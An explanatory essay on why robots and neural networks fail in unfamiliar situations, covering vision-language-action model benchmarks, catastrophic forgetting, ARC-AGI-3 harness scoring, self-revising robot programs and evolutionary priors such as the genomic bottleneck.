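Robots got into states they couldn't recover from well before developers trained them to turn camera images directly into movements. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency, asked robots to carry out disaster-response tasks such as opening doors and climbing stairs. Many of them fell over at the 2015 finals, some more than once, according to the review *When neuro-robots go wrong* (2023). The falls show how serious an error becomes when a robot can't recover from it, because most of the robots could not get up unaided. They are not evidence about neural networks, since engineers had written most of the control software and human operators guided the robots from a distance.

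Pepper, a humanoid robot from the Japanese company SoftBank, was meant to entertain people in nursing homes and welcome bank customers, but it disappointed in both jobs. The review attributes this to a poor understanding of its surroundings and poor handling of unplanned events. But the book it cites came out in 2007, years before Pepper, so it can't be a diagnosis of Pepper's failures. The review gives a clearer case from a Japanese hotel, where robots mistook guests' snoring for requests and woke them up. That failure didn't involve a growing error.

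### How a vision-language-action model produces a movement

Most robot policies that researchers now test are vision-language-action models. These usually start as vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text from the web to do things like answer questions about a picture. Developers then train them further on robot demonstrations.

To choose a movement, the model divides each camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It also turns the words of the instruction and, in many models, the positions of the arm's joints into lists of numbers. Its layers combine these lists, so the word "bowl" can affect how the model processes the patches that show a bowl. An output stage then converts the result into movements.

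Some models divide each direction of movement into numbered bins and choose a bin the way a language model chooses a word. Others, including π0, use flow matching. In training, the developers mix a demonstrated sequence of movements, a₁, with random numbers, a₀:

a_t = t · a₁ + (1 − t) · a₀, with t between 0 and 1.

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict a₁ − a₀, the direction from the random numbers to the real movements. In use, it starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several small steps, following its predictions, until they form a usable sequence of movements. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two output stages on the same vision-language model. In simulated two-arm tasks, the version with bins succeeded in 18.3% of runs and the version with flow matching in 30.4%.

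A robot can plan a sequence of movements, called a chunk, in a single decision. A chunk might contain 48 movements and last 1.6 seconds, so a task of 480 movements takes 10 decisions instead of 480. This gives the robot fewer chances to leave the familiar path, but if an object slips, the robot can't respond until the next chunk is ready.

Training on web data helps a model much more with what to do than with how to do it. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that can move a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it learned what she looks like from the web and how to move a can from demonstrations. The same robot would fail to untie a shoelace if nobody had demonstrated untying, even though the web has plenty of text about shoelaces.

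### Familiar tasks with one thing changed

In 2025, *LIBERO-Plus* showed that a new camera position or starting pose could make leading models fail most of the time. Later models have done much better. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) collected scores for 15 models, including their own, in *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report*. All the scores are zero-shot, meaning the models were not trained on the altered scenes. According to their developers, OpenVLA succeeds in about 77% of runs on the unaltered tasks and its successor OpenVLA-OFT in about 97%.

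| Full success after a change in | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Best of the 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% | 75.8% | 84.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% | 79.4% | 89.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Sensor noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 89.6% | 94.8% |
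| Layout | 28.5% | 74.2% | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| All changes together | 15.6% | 69.6% | 85.7% | 89.6% |

Zhang and colleagues measured the best overall score, 89.6%, on their own model in July 2026, and different models score best on different types of change. Still, the improvement over OpenVLA is too large to dismiss. Changes in lighting now have almost no effect, but a new camera position, starting pose or instruction wording still makes even the best models fail in at least 10% of runs.

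A high score on *LIBERO-Plus* is weak evidence that a model can handle larger changes. π0.5 handled 87.0% of the benchmark's altered layouts, but it usually failed when Singh and Kanjilal moved the target item 28 cm. The benchmark also keeps the tasks the same, so a model can do well on it without being able to do any task it wasn't trained on.

### Tasks that nobody demonstrated

Studies of new tasks often report two measures that are easy to confuse. Full success is the share of runs in which the robot finishes the task. Task progress gives partial credit for the stages the robot completes, averaged over runs. A robot that always picks up a mug but never hangs it on the hook might score 50% for task progress and 0% for full success.

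Ye and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA built a robot policy called DreamZero from a model that generates video. DreamZero, which they call a world action model, predicts the next moments of camera footage together with the movements that would produce them. They trained it on about 500 hours of recordings in which people steered a two-armed robot through everyday work in 22 places. They tested it in new places on ten tasks that were not in the recordings, such as ironing, painting with a brush and untying shoelaces.

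On ten new tasks, DreamZero averaged 39.5% task progress over 80 runs, compared with 16.3% for vision-language-action models that had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. Models without that earlier robot training stayed below 1%. Ye and colleagues don't give full success rates for these tasks, but they give both task progress and full success rates for 20 other new tasks on a one-armed robot.

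| New tasks, one-armed robot | Task progress | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 49% | 22.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 31% | 12.5% |
| π0.5 | 33% | 7.5% |

Each policy had 40 runs, so these success rates mean 9, 5 and 3 finished tasks. DreamZero's lead is encouraging, but it comes from only a few runs. The other models' progress scores overstate their ability. On the two-armed robot, Ye and colleagues saw these models reach for objects and try to grasp them whatever the instruction was, which can earn partial credit without any attempt at the new task.

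Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the ten tasks raised DreamZero's average progress on those nine from 38.3% to 54.3%. This is an easy way to teach a robot, since the video contained no record of any robot's movements. But those tasks were no longer new to the model, so the higher figure doesn't measure how it handles unfamiliar tasks.

Other new tasks are hard because the obvious solution doesn't work. *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated problems of this kind for two robot arms. In one, the robot has to pick up a bank card lying flat on the table, which it can do by first pushing the card to the edge. In another, it has to get a cube out of a deep cup, and an altered version fixes the cup to the table. Other alterations add traps, such as a board that looks like a stiff lever but is soft. The researchers trained π0 and π0.5 on 50 demonstrations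 of the original problems and none of the altered ones. They also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, without training it on the demonstrations.

| Average over ten families of tasks | Full success, original | Full success, altered | Progress, original | Progress, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 13.4% | 9.3% | 59% | 52% |
| π0.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 59% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.0% | 27.7% | 76% | 67% |

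Progress and completion rates can differ widely. In a task that involved holding a cup, π0 averaged 66% progress but completed none of its 50 runs. When tasks were altered, the trained robot policies succeeded about a third less often, and Astra about a fifth less often. Lin and colleagues warn that an altered task may require an action, such as scooping, that none of the demonstrations contained. Poor scores may therefore come from missing examples as well as from weak reasoning, and the experiment can't fully separate the two.

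MESA, the simulated test by Wilcox and colleagues, groups new tasks by what is new about them. Its main one-arm training set has 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks. The best model, π0.5, averaged 52.0% full success with one arm and 48.7% with two. With one arm, it succeeded in 55.4% of runs when the target object was an unfamiliar example of a familiar kind, 46.7% when the task combined familiar parts in a new way, and 26.4% when the kind of object was new.

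Every scene also contained other objects that the robot could move by mistake. If S is the rate at which a policy completes the right task and D the rate at which it completes a wrong one, the share of completed tasks that match the instruction is

L = S / (S + D).

When π0.5 moved something, it moved the right object 87.6% of the time on familiar tasks but only 44.1% of the time with new kinds of object. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, working through a simple interface and without any training on these tasks, succeeded in 52.4% of the two-armed runs with new kinds of object, compared with 18.6% for π0.5. This suggests that many of π0.5's failures there began with failing to recognise the object. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 13 times as long as the robot's movements did, so it couldn't have controlled a real arm at normal speed.

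π0.5 had mixed results when combining skills in new ways. It put a fish in a pan in 72% of runs and garlic in a pan in 78%. If success on one had no effect on the other, it should have managed both in about 56% of runs. When the instruction asked for both, it failed all 50 runs. It may have stopped after one item, misread the longer instruction, or ended up beside the pan in a state where no demonstration had started. Its training tasks with drawers included only opening and filling one or filling and closing one, yet it opened a drawer, put a carrot in it and closed it in 46% of runs. A general inability to combine skills therefore doesn't explain both results.

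Wilcox and colleagues also tested three models trained on real robot data, without giving them any of MESA's demonstrations. The models completed between 0.23% and 1.77% of the intermediate subtasks. These are not success rates for full tasks, and the researchers warn that they are too low to rank the models or to show how well the simulation reflects real-world performance.

### What happens when researchers change one factor

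If errors compound, a policy should do much better when someone puts it back in a familiar state. *HarmoWAM* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this with real robots that had to stack drink cans and put flowers in a vase. One policy used a video model's internal features to choose its movements. In scenes with a new background, new positions or new objects, it reached the target in only 19 of 60 runs. When the researchers started the arm near the target, it handled the object correctly in 57 of 60. The policy could still handle the objects but usually failed to reach them. The experiment doesn't show whether the arm drifted off course gradually or set off in the wrong direction, as a policy relying on a shortcut would.

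Lin and colleagues tested whether a planner does better when it makes a new plan after every action instead of following one plan to the end. They gave it the exact positions of all objects, and the simulator carried out its movements perfectly. Replanning raised its success rate by 27.4 percentage points on the original tasks and 29.3 on the altered ones. This is good evidence that feedback during a task prevents failures, though the planner's weights stayed fixed, so the improvement didn't come from learning.

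In MESA, more demonstrations per task almost always helped, which gives some support to the claim that robots simply have too little data. But π0.5 with 10 demonstrations per task beat π0 with 100, so what a model learned beforehand can matter more than the size of the final training set. Comparing π0 with a version of the same network that skipped its earlier training on a large collection of robot data isolates the effect of earlier training better. That training raised average success from 22.8% to 31.7% with one arm, but made almost no difference with two (30.4% without it and 29.6% with it). The quality of individual demonstrations may matter too, and Agia describes a method that traces a policy's successes and failures to particular demonstrations so that developers can choose which to keep.

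More varied training data may also help robots in unfamiliar surroundings. Ye and colleagues trained one version of DreamZero on 500 hours of varied recordings and another on 500 hours in which people repeated 70 tasks with similar object positions. On easy pick-and-place tasks in new surroundings, average progress was 50% with the varied data and 33% with the repetitive data. These figures measure progress on the tasks, not how often the robot fully completed them. The gap is a little over two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could be.

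Wilcox and colleagues got less encouraging results when they added 10 demonstrations of each of 736 further tasks and kept the number of training steps the same. π0 improved from 42.2% to 54.4% when objects appeared on the other side of the table, but fell from 11.6% to 8.7% on new kinds of object. π0.5 showed no significant change on any of the five tests. The added tasks reused the same actions with different objects, whereas DreamZero's varied recordings came from long stretches of ordinary work in different places. Training with more objects may therefore help a robot less than training in a wider range of situations, though nobody has compared the two directly.

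Felix and Yanase (2026) argue in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* that the range of recorded situations will stay narrow as long as a few paid teams collect the data, because each team records only situations it can foresee and reach. They want many independent developers to contribute data. The argument is plausible, but they offer only a plan for testing it and no results, and they are developing a robot and software platform for collecting data this way.

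Another explanation is that an ordinary vision-language-action model learns which movement usually follows a given image, without predicting what the movement will do. DreamZero predicts the result as video. After each chunk of actions, it replaces the predicted video with real camera images, so errors in the video don't accumulate. Most of its failures began with a wrong prediction, which the arm then followed closely.

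This explanation has not been tested in isolation. When Ye and colleagues trained ordinary models of similar size on the same varied recordings, those models made no progress on the easy tasks, compared with DreamZero's 50%. But DreamZero had also learned from web video before it saw a robot, while the others had learned from still images and text, so its advantage could come from that earlier training or from predicting future scenes. In the *LIBERO-Plus* comparison, models that predict future scenes score from 25.0% to 89.6% and the others from 15.6% to 86.6%, so prediction alone does not ensure a high score.

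A robot's performance also depends on how it uses its predictions. Feng and colleagues tested a second policy built on the same video model as the first. This policy generated video of the next few moments, then worked out the robot's movements from the frames. It reached the target in all 60 runs in changed scenes, but handled the object correctly in only 33. The researchers' own system, HarmoWAM, therefore switches between the two approaches, using the generated video to reach the object and the internal features to handle it.

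Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, attributes much of the problem to touch and hardware. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that videos of hands don't capture what the hands feel, and that people rely on thousands of touch sensors in their hands to handle objects well. If he is right, more video won't give robots human dexterity.

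Lin and colleagues' results fit part of this view. Their planner with perfect movements solved 60.8% of the original tasks. A similar planner, also given every object's location but forced to act through a hand-written controller, solved 7.0%. Planning alone was clearly not enough, although a better controller might have closed much of the gap. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded more than twice as often as π0 with the same cameras and arms, and without any sense of touch.

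People can also do many of these tasks by steering the robots remotely, which is how developers get demonstrations. If an operator can do a task with the same arm, poor hardware can't be the main reason a policy fails at it. But poor hardware can keep a task out of the training data. Ye and colleagues had to leave cart-pulling out of one experiment because their operators couldn't do it with that robot, and they don't expect DreamZero to manage jobs that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key. None of these experiments compared the same policy with and without touch sensors, so they don't test Brooks's main claim.

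## Learning while the new situation lasts

A robot that misses an object, for whatever reason, could still finish the job if it learned from the miss. But most networks' weights stay fixed during use, so people have to supply each adaptation, for example by recording new demonstrations or sending a software update to a whole fleet of cars. Kriuk adds that a large network can't change its own structure either, even for a problem that suits a simple decision tree.

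### Why developers freeze the weights

Freezing a network's weights makes it easier to test, because the network people use is the same one that passed the tests. Developers also freeze the weights because new training can destroy old skills. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number, as in 4 + 1, and then to add two. The network learned the second set of sums easily but lost the first set almost at once. Researchers now call this catastrophic forgetting.

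Suppose a robot has to close a tap by turning it 60 degrees clockwise and open a jar by turning its lid 60 degrees anticlockwise, which we can write as +60 and −60. Its network adds a weight w, which both tasks share, to a weight that belongs to one object:

tap turn = w + t and lid turn = w + l.

All three weights start at zero. Training on the tap changes w and t equally because they contribute equally to the error, so both end at 30. The developers then train the network on the lid alone. At first it turns the lid by +30 degrees, which is 90 degrees off, and training splits the correction equally between w and l. This gives w = −15 and l = −45, so the lid correctly turns by −60 degrees. But the tap now turns by only −15 + 30 = 15 degrees, so the water keeps running.

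The network could have learned both skills. With w = 0, t = 60 and l = −60, it would get both turns right, and training would have found these values if every step had used both examples, because their effects on w would have cancelled. Developers can therefore prevent forgetting by mixing old examples into new training, but they have to keep the old examples and retrain on them each time. They could also hold w at 30 while the network learns the lid. Then l would become −90, and both turns would be right. But protecting more weights leaves fewer for learning anything else.

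Long training can also make a network worse at learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two ImageNet categories apart. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. The researchers tested each network only on the task it had just learned, so forgetting earlier tasks can't explain the decline. They largely prevented it by continually resetting a few of the least useful units to random weights.

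### Learning an exception without losing the rule

A new situation often requires an exception to a rule that still holds everywhere else. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, trained simulated robots to carry out orders made of a verb, a colour and a shape, such as "watch magenta pillar". The robots practised 60 of the 180 possible orders, and by the end of training they succeeded 85.1% of the time on the orders they had never practised.

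In another experiment, two orders swapped meanings. A robot told to watch the magenta pillar had to go near the green pole, and a robot told to be near the green pole had to watch the magenta pillar. After 60,000 rounds of training, ten robots averaged 83% success on practised orders, 74% on unpractised ones and 51% on the two exceptions, where individual robots ranged from 5% to 90%. Success on unpractised orders was 11 percentage points higher in the experiment without exceptions, so the exceptions may also have interfered with learning the general rule.

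In nine of the ten robots, success on the exceptions rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level. Children do something similar when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. The robots first learned each order separately. As their networks formed a general meaning for "watch", they applied it to the exception too. Tinker and colleagues found that one robot's network grouped "watch magenta pillar" with the other "watch" orders halfway through training, but with the "be near" orders by the end.

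The exceptions were part of training, so these robots did not adapt during use. A household robot that needed thousands of rounds to learn that one cupboard door slides instead of swinging would be little help to its owner.

### Adapting without permanent changes

A language model can adapt while its weights stay fixed, because its output depends on all the text in its prompt. Lake and Baroni's transformer, for example, inferred the meanings of made-up words by comparing the examples in its prompt. The adaptation disappears when the examples are removed from the prompt, so it can't overwrite what the model learned in training.

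In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet designed a test of this ability, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average. Language models that answer without first reasoning at length still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, so examples in the prompt are not enough on their own. Models that reason before answering do much better. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

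Test-time training changes the weights, but only in a temporary copy of the network. The program takes the solved pairs from one puzzle and makes more of them, for instance by rotating the grids and swapping colours. It trains the copy to predict the second grid of each pair, uses it to solve the puzzle, and then deletes the copy. This method scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles in 2024. In 2025 a team from NVIDIA combined it with artificially generated puzzles and won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 24%, using a fairly small model. Because the copy is deleted, it does no harm if training makes it forget what the network had learned before, but nothing it learns from one puzzle helps with the next.

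Both methods need solved examples. A robot in a new situation usually has none, but it can get information by acting. An AI agent that can write code might try a few moves, write a small program that predicts their results, compare its predictions with what happens next, and correct the program where they differ. Once the predictions are reliable, the agent can use the program to plan. A program also keeps its rules separate, so the agent can correct the rule for lids without changing the rule for taps.

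ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run of this kind in a maze game with guards. Astra first wrote a program that found its way through the maze. It later wrote separate programs for combat and moving patrols, and a tool that checked its predictions against the screen. Much smaller models can use the same method. ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first milestone prize in its ARC-AGI-3 competition to a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python.

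### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a system can learn a small video game by playing it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, and a model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games rely on what the foundation calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide, and contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't matter. Of the 135 games, 110 are unpublished, and they share few mechanics with the public ones.

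The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If people typically finish a level in h actions and the model takes a, the level's score, as *Schema* (2026) writes it, is

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

The foundation's own formula applies the cap before squaring, which only matters when the model beats the human figure. A model that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25% on the level, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. In practice, testers stop a model at five times the human figure. Later levels count for more, because level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. A model that finishes the first three of five levels with twice the human number of actions therefore scores

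0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 10%

for that game. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model completed, and the overall score is the average over all games. Thinking costs nothing, so a model can spend as long as it likes on each move.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. It accepted only games that met this standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

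The April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model at the benchmark's release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and determines what the model can remember between moves.

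Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep, and every company's model plays under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. The table shows Astra's scores under both, at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
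|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9% therefore measures Astra together with OpenAI's memory software, so we can't fairly compare it with another model's score on the Standard harness. Many news reports still compared it with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

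OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard setup so that comparisons between companies are fair. A common harness is better for comparing models, but people who play these games can remember why they made their last move, which Sol could not do under the official harness.

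With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the 62.7% run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Robots that revise their own programs

A robot gripping a towel can repeat a movement and get a different result, unlike a player repeating a move in a game with fixed rules. In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tried the program-writing method on a real robot with two arms. One AI agent decides what to try next, and another writes the programs, runs them on the robot and works out why they failed. The agents store facts about the robot, records of earlier attempts and reusable code, but the weights of the underlying model never change.

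When the robot had to unfold a towel, for example, its gripper kept closing in the air. The agent compared the table height stored in its program with the wrist camera's measurement and found the stored value was 25 to 35 mm too high. It rewrote the program to use the camera's measurement, and the gripper caught the towel on its next descent.

Detailed feedback seems to matter a great deal for this kind of learning. On four simulated tasks, agents revised their programs five times. When agents were told little more than whether each attempt had succeeded, their final programs worked in 15.3% of test runs, compared with 54.2% when they received video and a record of the robot arm's movements. Each task had only one development session per type of feedback, so luck may account for some of the difference.

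Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents write more robust programs when told what might vary. Agents first wrote programs for simulated tasks without knowing how the hidden test scenes would differ. The researchers then told the agents the limits of the workspace and the range of positions and angles to expect, and let them continue exploring and revising. On six "open" tasks, in which the robot has to interpret an instruction or solve an equation, average success rose from 14.4% to 51.0%. Success on a general pickup task rose from 0% to 74.4%, but success at picking an object from a conveyor belt by its picture stayed at 18.2%. In another group of tasks, success at swapping blocks fell from 68.2% to 59.1%.

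As the researchers point out, the agents had extra time to explore as well as the description, so the experiment doesn't show how much the description contributed. A second group of agents with the same extra time but no description would have separated the two effects. The description also came from people, the kind of help Kriuk says machines still depend on. The agents finished their programs before the test, so the robots weren't learning during the hidden scenes.

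A test on the real robot comes closer to adaptation during use. The robot had to plug a network cable into a computer, and after ten days of development no program could do it alone. The robot failed in all 4 recorded scripted attempts, but succeeded in 10 of 17 when GPT-6 Astra examined the situation between stages and decided what to do next. The samples are small, and people made checks during some of the pauses between stages. Agents could also get stuck revising the details of an unsuitable method. On a simulated pickup task, success improved only after a person suggested an image-recognition model that the agent had overlooked.

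### How much depends on earlier training

Astra learned during a game through its notes and reasoning while its weights stayed fixed, so frozen weights alone can't explain brittleness. Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI let it keep more of its notes and reasoning. A typical robot policy can't keep such a record, so after a missed grasp it will probably make almost the same movement again. Remembering the failed attempt may matter more than being able to change the weights, provided the policy has learned how to use that memory.

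Astra's scores also count against the claim that networks can't combine what they know in new ways, since the later levels require this. The scores are compatible with the view that flexible reasoning needs something like a workspace. They are much weaker evidence about how networks handle unfamiliar sights or compounding errors, because the model receives each grid as text, every action has a predictable result, and nothing changes while the model thinks. Robots don't have these advantages. In a comparison from late October 2026, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, Astra averaged 22.5% success on 42 simulated robot tasks.

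Earlier training clearly made a difference. Sol and Astra both played under the Standard harness, so most of the gain from 7.8% to 62.7% presumably came from how OpenAI trained the newer model. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models reason well only in fields where their training supplied enough knowledge and checkable answers. The foundation also suspects that companies, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to the colours those puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

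If OpenAI trained Astra on many small puzzle games, the hidden games may have been new to it only in their details. That would fit the training-data account, except that Astra would have learned how to work out unfamiliar games, which is far more useful than learning any particular game. It might still fail in situations that don't resemble games at all. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

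Astra's reliance on earlier learning doesn't make its adaptation less real, since people also bring years of experience to their first attempt at a game. The robot experiments show the same reliance on a smaller scale. Wang and colleagues' agents averaged 40.0% success on eight new tasks when they had a library of skills from earlier tasks, and 21.3% without it, though the library didn't help on three of the tasks. Tinker and colleagues' robots, which had no such library and no built-in knowledge of objects or language, needed tens of thousands of rounds to learn a few dozen orders.

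These results don't show how broad the earlier training has to be, or whether pretraining can replace what evolution gave animals. One test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes puzzle games, and give both the same memory. If the model trained without games also learned the hidden games quickly, its ability to adapt would extend well beyond the kinds of task it had practised.

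## The missing evolutionary history

People who blame brittleness on a missing evolutionary history may mean that evolution gives animals useful structure at birth, such as an expectation that hidden objects still exist. Or they may mean that lineages that can't survive surprises die out, whereas training keeps whatever scores best on the cases developers thought of. Either claim could be true without the other, since an animal might be born knowing a great deal and still die anywhere its ancestors had never lived.

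### What animals have before they learn

*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Many animals have almost no time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Upbringing may also make no difference. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) describes a more extreme case, in which researchers blocked all activity in the nerve cells of developing fish. As soon as the activity returned, the fish could swim and respond appropriately to what they saw, so they can't have learned these skills through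 practice.

These examples show that animals inherit a lot, but not that what they inherit helps in novel situations. A mouse that digs the same kind of burrow as its parents wherever it grows up is following a fixed habit. An innate prior is structure present before individual learning that favours some solutions over others. It helps with novelty only if it holds in surroundings the animal has never encountered. The psychologist Gary Marcus listed candidates in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), including representations of objects, of paths and obstacles, and of cause and effect. Innate structure can also speed up learning. Rat pups begin to form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, because they already have the machinery for making maps and only need to learn the particular place.

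Artificial networks also start with built-in assumptions, or priors. A convolutional network applies the same weights to every part of an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each location. Engineers chose that prior, partly by copying the visual system. Researchers disagree about which other priors a network needs and whether enough training can supply them.

### A genome too small to list every connection

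Zador compares the size of the human genome with the size of the brain's wiring diagram. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. To name the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A full list would therefore need

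37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter described wiring.

The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. It has 302 neurons, so a table with one yes-or-no entry for every pair takes 302², or about 91,000, bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. The wiring is in fact largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain.

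A human genome has to encode rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of connections. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. Zador calls this compression of the brain's wiring into the genome the genomic bottleneck, and suspects that it is beneficial. A short rule can't include the details of one ancestor's surroundings, so it should favour wiring that is useful in many environments.

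The arithmetic gives only an upper limit on how much wiring an animal can inherit, and animals may inherit far less. Whatever the genome can't specify has to come from chance or experience, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Experiments are needed to determine whether a bottleneck favours general solutions.

### Networks grown from an artificial genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small network as the genome of a larger one. The small network takes the labels of two neurons in the larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair builds the larger network. The researchers trained the larger network for a short time, fitted the small one to the resulting weights, rebuilt the larger one from it, and repeated the cycle. They then measured how well a newly built network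 performed before any training of its own.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy when built | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random weights would give 10% accuracy on either task. Shuffling the generated weights among the connections also reduced accuracy on the digits to 10%, so the arrangement of strong and weak connections mattered, not just the mix.

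A short genome can therefore hold a working skill. But each genome had evolved on the task it was tested on, and it helped with some new tasks but not others. Networks built from the digit genome learned to classify clothing somewhat more slowly than networks with random weights, as though they first had to unlearn the digits. The photograph genome cut the training needed to learn house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, but so did copying all the trained weights without compression. Compression did better than direct copying only when the researchers transferred just the first layer or two. With the first layer alone, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes and the direct copy after 4.8.

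The most relevant test of brittleness used a simulated cheetah rewarded for moving forward. Ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as flipping over and gliding along on its back, while networks compressed through the bottleneck ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues then raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks did badly at first but improved after several hundred attempts. The uncompressed ones learned much more slowly because they had to abandon their odd gaits. The bottleneck therefore made relearning easier by preventing a kind of shortcut, but it didn't prevent the initial failure.

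Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a small network to generate the connections between copies of one module in a larger network. The larger network had to keep up to 40 binary digits in memory. When they added random noise to those connections, the generated networks were more robust than directly trained ones, as long as the modules had fewer than 60 neurons. This is tolerance of damage, like the graceful degradation that early connectionists promised, and it is little evidence of how the networks would handle a change in their surroundings. The noise also had the same absolute size for both kinds of network, although their weights differed in scale, so it may have disturbed one kind less than the other.

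### Chicks and networks with the same experience

Newborn animals offer a more direct test of innate structure. Chicks are well suited to this because they can see and walk soon after hatching, so researchers can control everything a chick has ever seen. According to *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021), chicks raised with a single object, visible only from a limited range of angles, later recognise it from new angles. As the evolutionary account predicts, an animal with almost no experience can handle a change in viewing angle that causes image classifiers trained on a million photographs to fail.

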